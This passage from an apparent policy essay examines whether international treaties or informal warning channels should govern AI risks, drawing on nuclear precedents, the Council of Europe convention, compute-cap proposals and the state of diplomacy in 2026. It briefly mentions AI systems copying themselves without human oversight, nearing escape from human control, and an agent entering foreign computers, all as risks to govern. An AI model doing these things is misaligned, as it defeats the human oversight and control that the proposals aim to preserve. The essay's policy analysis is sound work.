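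Fukushima did not produce another treaty as quickly as Chernobyl had. According to Eco-Business' *UN atom agency sees "significant" nuclear safety progress*, the IAEA approved a plan of voluntary steps six months after the accident, and some countries criticised it for not making more of them mandatory. Agreements have also been slow to follow other shocks. The Japan Economic Foundation links the September 2001 attacks to an amendment on protecting nuclear material, but governments adopted it only in July 2005, and it took effect in 2016. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

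Chernobyl is therefore the exception among these four cases, probably because of the combination of a nearly finished text, modest duties and an existing agency to carry them out.

### The treaty that exists

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. It covers the use of AI by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country can apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in some other way.

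The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As with the EU rules, lawyers could therefore dispute whether the convention would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

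The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A signature alone creates few obligations, so the United States, which signed under Biden, won't have to carry out the convention's main duties unless it ratifies. The convention provides for ratifying states to exchange useful information, but it doesn't set up an emergency desk, contact points or deadlines for warnings. It is mainly about rights and would do little for State B at hour 11.

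### Red lines and limits on development

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign backed by former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody may cross. Its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists engineered pandemics and large-scale disinformation among the dangers. Some of these red lines would restrict what people do with AI, while others would restrict what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human oversight. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, governments would define the limits, scientists would develop verifiable standards, and negotiators would eventually turn them into a binding treaty.

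A vague red line is easy to support, but negotiators would have to decide, for example, whether a model crosses it if the model has copied itself in a laboratory test but never elsewhere. In early December 2026 ministers were still calling for talks on a global agreement to begin, so the campaign was almost certain to miss its deadline.

Other proposals would limit development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban training any AI system with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed treaty also includes emergency response plans and new communication channels, so one text could contain both a limit and a crisis mechanism. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would allow training above such a threshold but would require audits of the models and of the company's information security and management. The Existential Risk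 Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have countries, including at least the United States and China, promise to halt unsafe training once AI gets too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come.

The strictest proposals would stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before it is close to being built. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no foreseeable technical method would keep such systems under control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for a coordinated slowdown without a ban, relying on verification and evaluations. Two weeks after the declaration's launch in July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they could be close to automating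 AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

Choosing a trigger for these proposals is difficult. Officials can measure computation, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The danger itself is being close to losing control, which nobody knows how to measure. Experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries cooperate badly when they don't know where a threshold lies.

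### Why limits need verification

A government that keeps its side of an agreement takes a different risk with a limit than with a warning channel.

| | If the other side keeps its word | If the other side secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on development | Both face less danger | The government that complied falls behind and faces the danger anyway |
| Warning channel | Each hears of incidents sooner | The government hears nothing, as before, and has paid for a desk |

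If a government fails to send a warning it promised through a crisis channel, the government expecting it is left about where it started, provided it hasn't cut its own monitoring because it relied on that promise. Technicians can check any warning that does arrive against their own records. But when one government breaks an agreed limit, another that complied can end up worse off than if it had never signed. Each government will therefore want evidence that the others are complying, both before it stops and afterwards. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, recognises in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify compliance.

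Whether a country is deterred from a secret training run depends largely on its chance of getting caught, as it does for a company tempted to hide an incident. If the run is worth $50 billion to the country and getting caught would cost it $200 billion (both figures are invented), that chance must be above 25 per cent to deter it. Inspectors also have to catch the country in time, since a penalty a year later doesn't undo the training.

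That kind of verification does not yet exist. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that there is no credible way to check claims about training runs, model capabilities or safety measures. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or their records to find out, and China already objects to inspections that could expose its companies' model weights.

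A fixed limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. If a dangerous model needs eight times the permitted computation today, and better methods halve that requirement every year, a developer could build it legally in three years. The treaty would need a body with the authority to lower the limit, and states would give up more power by creating one than by agreeing on a number once.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

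The United States rejected global rules several times that autumn. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation after his September meeting with Xi: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation that could control or stifle AI. But according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" in his meeting with Xi. He seems to object to shared rules more than to contact between the two governments.

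China's statements were more favourable to a global agreement. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council in September for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Xi asked Trump for less. According to Xinhua's account, carried by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), he wanted the two countries to strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI safety risks, which could mean anything from a monthly phone call to a treaty. Beijing also gives up little by supporting a framework that needs everyone's consent while Washington refuses to give it.

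The Finnish and Norwegian initiative of 21 September was further from a treaty than news reports made it sound. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It asks UN members only to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA.

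The text had 22 signatories at its launch, the president of the European Commission and 21 others representing 20 countries, including two from Finland and one from Norway. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. By the end of October more than 30 leaders supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers let AI companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements. This would put pressure on American and Chinese companies even if their governments never joined a treaty, though it would put much less pressure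 on a company that gives its model weights away.

Singapore, one of the signatories, went further in the UN General Assembly, where its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked members to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. Such conventions usually begin with general duties and leave stricter ones to later protocols.

The call from EU ministers on 1 December was less formal than some headlines suggested, since the ministers were expressing individual views that did not commit the EU to negotiate. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, a summary of a Politico report, Hungary's technology minister was the one who wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement. France's minister spoke of a European role in shaping safety frameworks, and Estonia's of a global understanding of new risks.

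The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) also argue, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that warnings from technology companies' leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama.

Lawyers would have a precedent to start from. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. State B could argue that State A has a similar duty to warn once it knows about the agent. State A could reply that software on a company's servers is very different from a minefield. A treaty would settle that argument beforehand. It would not guarantee prompt compensation. Even after the court ruled against it, Albania did not settle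 its debt to Britain until the 1990s.

### Whether informal arrangements lead to treaties

Supporters of informal arrangements hope that officials who exchange warnings for a few years will come to trust each other enough to negotiate a binding agreement. Lee (2026) argues in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency safeguards are perhaps the minimum common ground while comprehensive regulation remains years away. Sceptics fear that a hotline will satisfy the public and remove the pressure for a treaty.

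History gives some support to both. The voluntary nuclear guidelines did become a treaty, but they mainly contributed its text. They can't have built much trust, since the Soviet Union didn't follow them when it mattered. The cyber norms are evidence for the other view. Governments reaffirmed them in 2021 and have since created a permanent UN forum, but the norms are still voluntary 22 years after the first meeting. That doesn't prove they delayed a treaty, because governments that disagree about self-defence in cyberspace might not have agreed on one anyway.

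The Washington-Moscow hotline is a poor example for either side. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, before the line was working. Using the hotline therefore can't have built the trust for the treaty, and the agreement to create it didn't remove the pressure for one. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments.

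Delay is probably most dangerous when an informal arrangement has no date for deciding whether it works. Governments could set a date at the start, such as two years in, and agree to begin talks on a binding duty to report if their records by then showed that a government had stayed silent about a serious incident. They could break this promise too, but they would have to do so despite a record of missed warnings.

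### Drafting a treaty before the crisis

Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready for a crisis. It says each draft must define the scope, the main duties and, in general terms, how to deal with non-compliance. The draft must also be modular, so that negotiators can adapt it to the crisis that happens, and rely on existing enforcement bodies as far as possible.

A treaty on AI warnings could meet most of these requirements, because officials could adapt the nuclear one.

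| 1986 notification convention | Possible AI version | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a release may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Warn if an AI system has entered, or may enter, another country's computers without permission | Whether the rule covers intelligence services |
| Warn "forthwith" | Warn within an hour of the government learning of it | Whether a government has learned of it when one agency has |
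| Keep a contact point available at all times | The same | Very little |
| May report other accidents | May report near misses | How to protect companies' secrets |
| Arbitration or a court, unless a state opts out | The same, without the opt-out | How to use secret evidence |

In the hospital case, the company reports to State A at hour 11, so State A would have to warn States B and C by hour 12. The third requirement is the weak point, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. That would give states an office to report to, but no means of enforcement.

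A draft limiting development would be much harder to prepare. Chatham House thinks drafters can leave difficult questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty for later. In a warning treaty they often can, since the 1986 convention works without inspections. In a treaty on limits, those questions are the main things governments must agree on. Leaving verification blank would save only a few weeks of drafting, because governments would still need years to negotiate it.

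The Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, Chatham House's main example, also had a large advantage because it amended the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country had already joined and which had its own fund, meetings and trade restrictions. AI negotiators would have to create all of that. Chatham House accepts that governments may still not use a finished draft, since that depends on political will at the time. But drafting one takes only a few officials, and the experience of 1986 suggests that having a draft ready can save a lot of time when governments are willing to act.

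### When an informal mechanism is not enough

An informal mechanism can work as long as every government benefits from sending warnings and loses little if another stays silent. The table lists situations in which a promise between officials or leaders is too weak.

| Situation | Why a promise is too weak | What a treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| A country must hold back while a rival could secretly continue | The country that complies may lose most | Inspections and penalties |
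| Foreign investigators or helpers need access to company records or hospital networks | Officials can't set aside privacy or liability laws | A duty to pass the necessary national laws |
| Several countries pay for shared staff or laboratories | The next budget can end the payments | Fixed contributions and a notice period |
| A government has already hidden a serious incident | Embarrassment did not work | A dispute procedure that it can't refuse |
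| The country at risk has little influence | Others may not bother to warn it | A duty to warn every affected state that has joined |

The need for a treaty is easiest to overlook when the country at risk has little influence over the country that could warn it, because powerful countries rarely face this situation. State A might warn State B without a treaty because the two trade heavily and State B could retaliate. If State C buys little from State A and has no experts of its own, a busy official in State A could leave the warning until morning. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gives a small member country next to a damaged reactor the same right to a warning as a large one.
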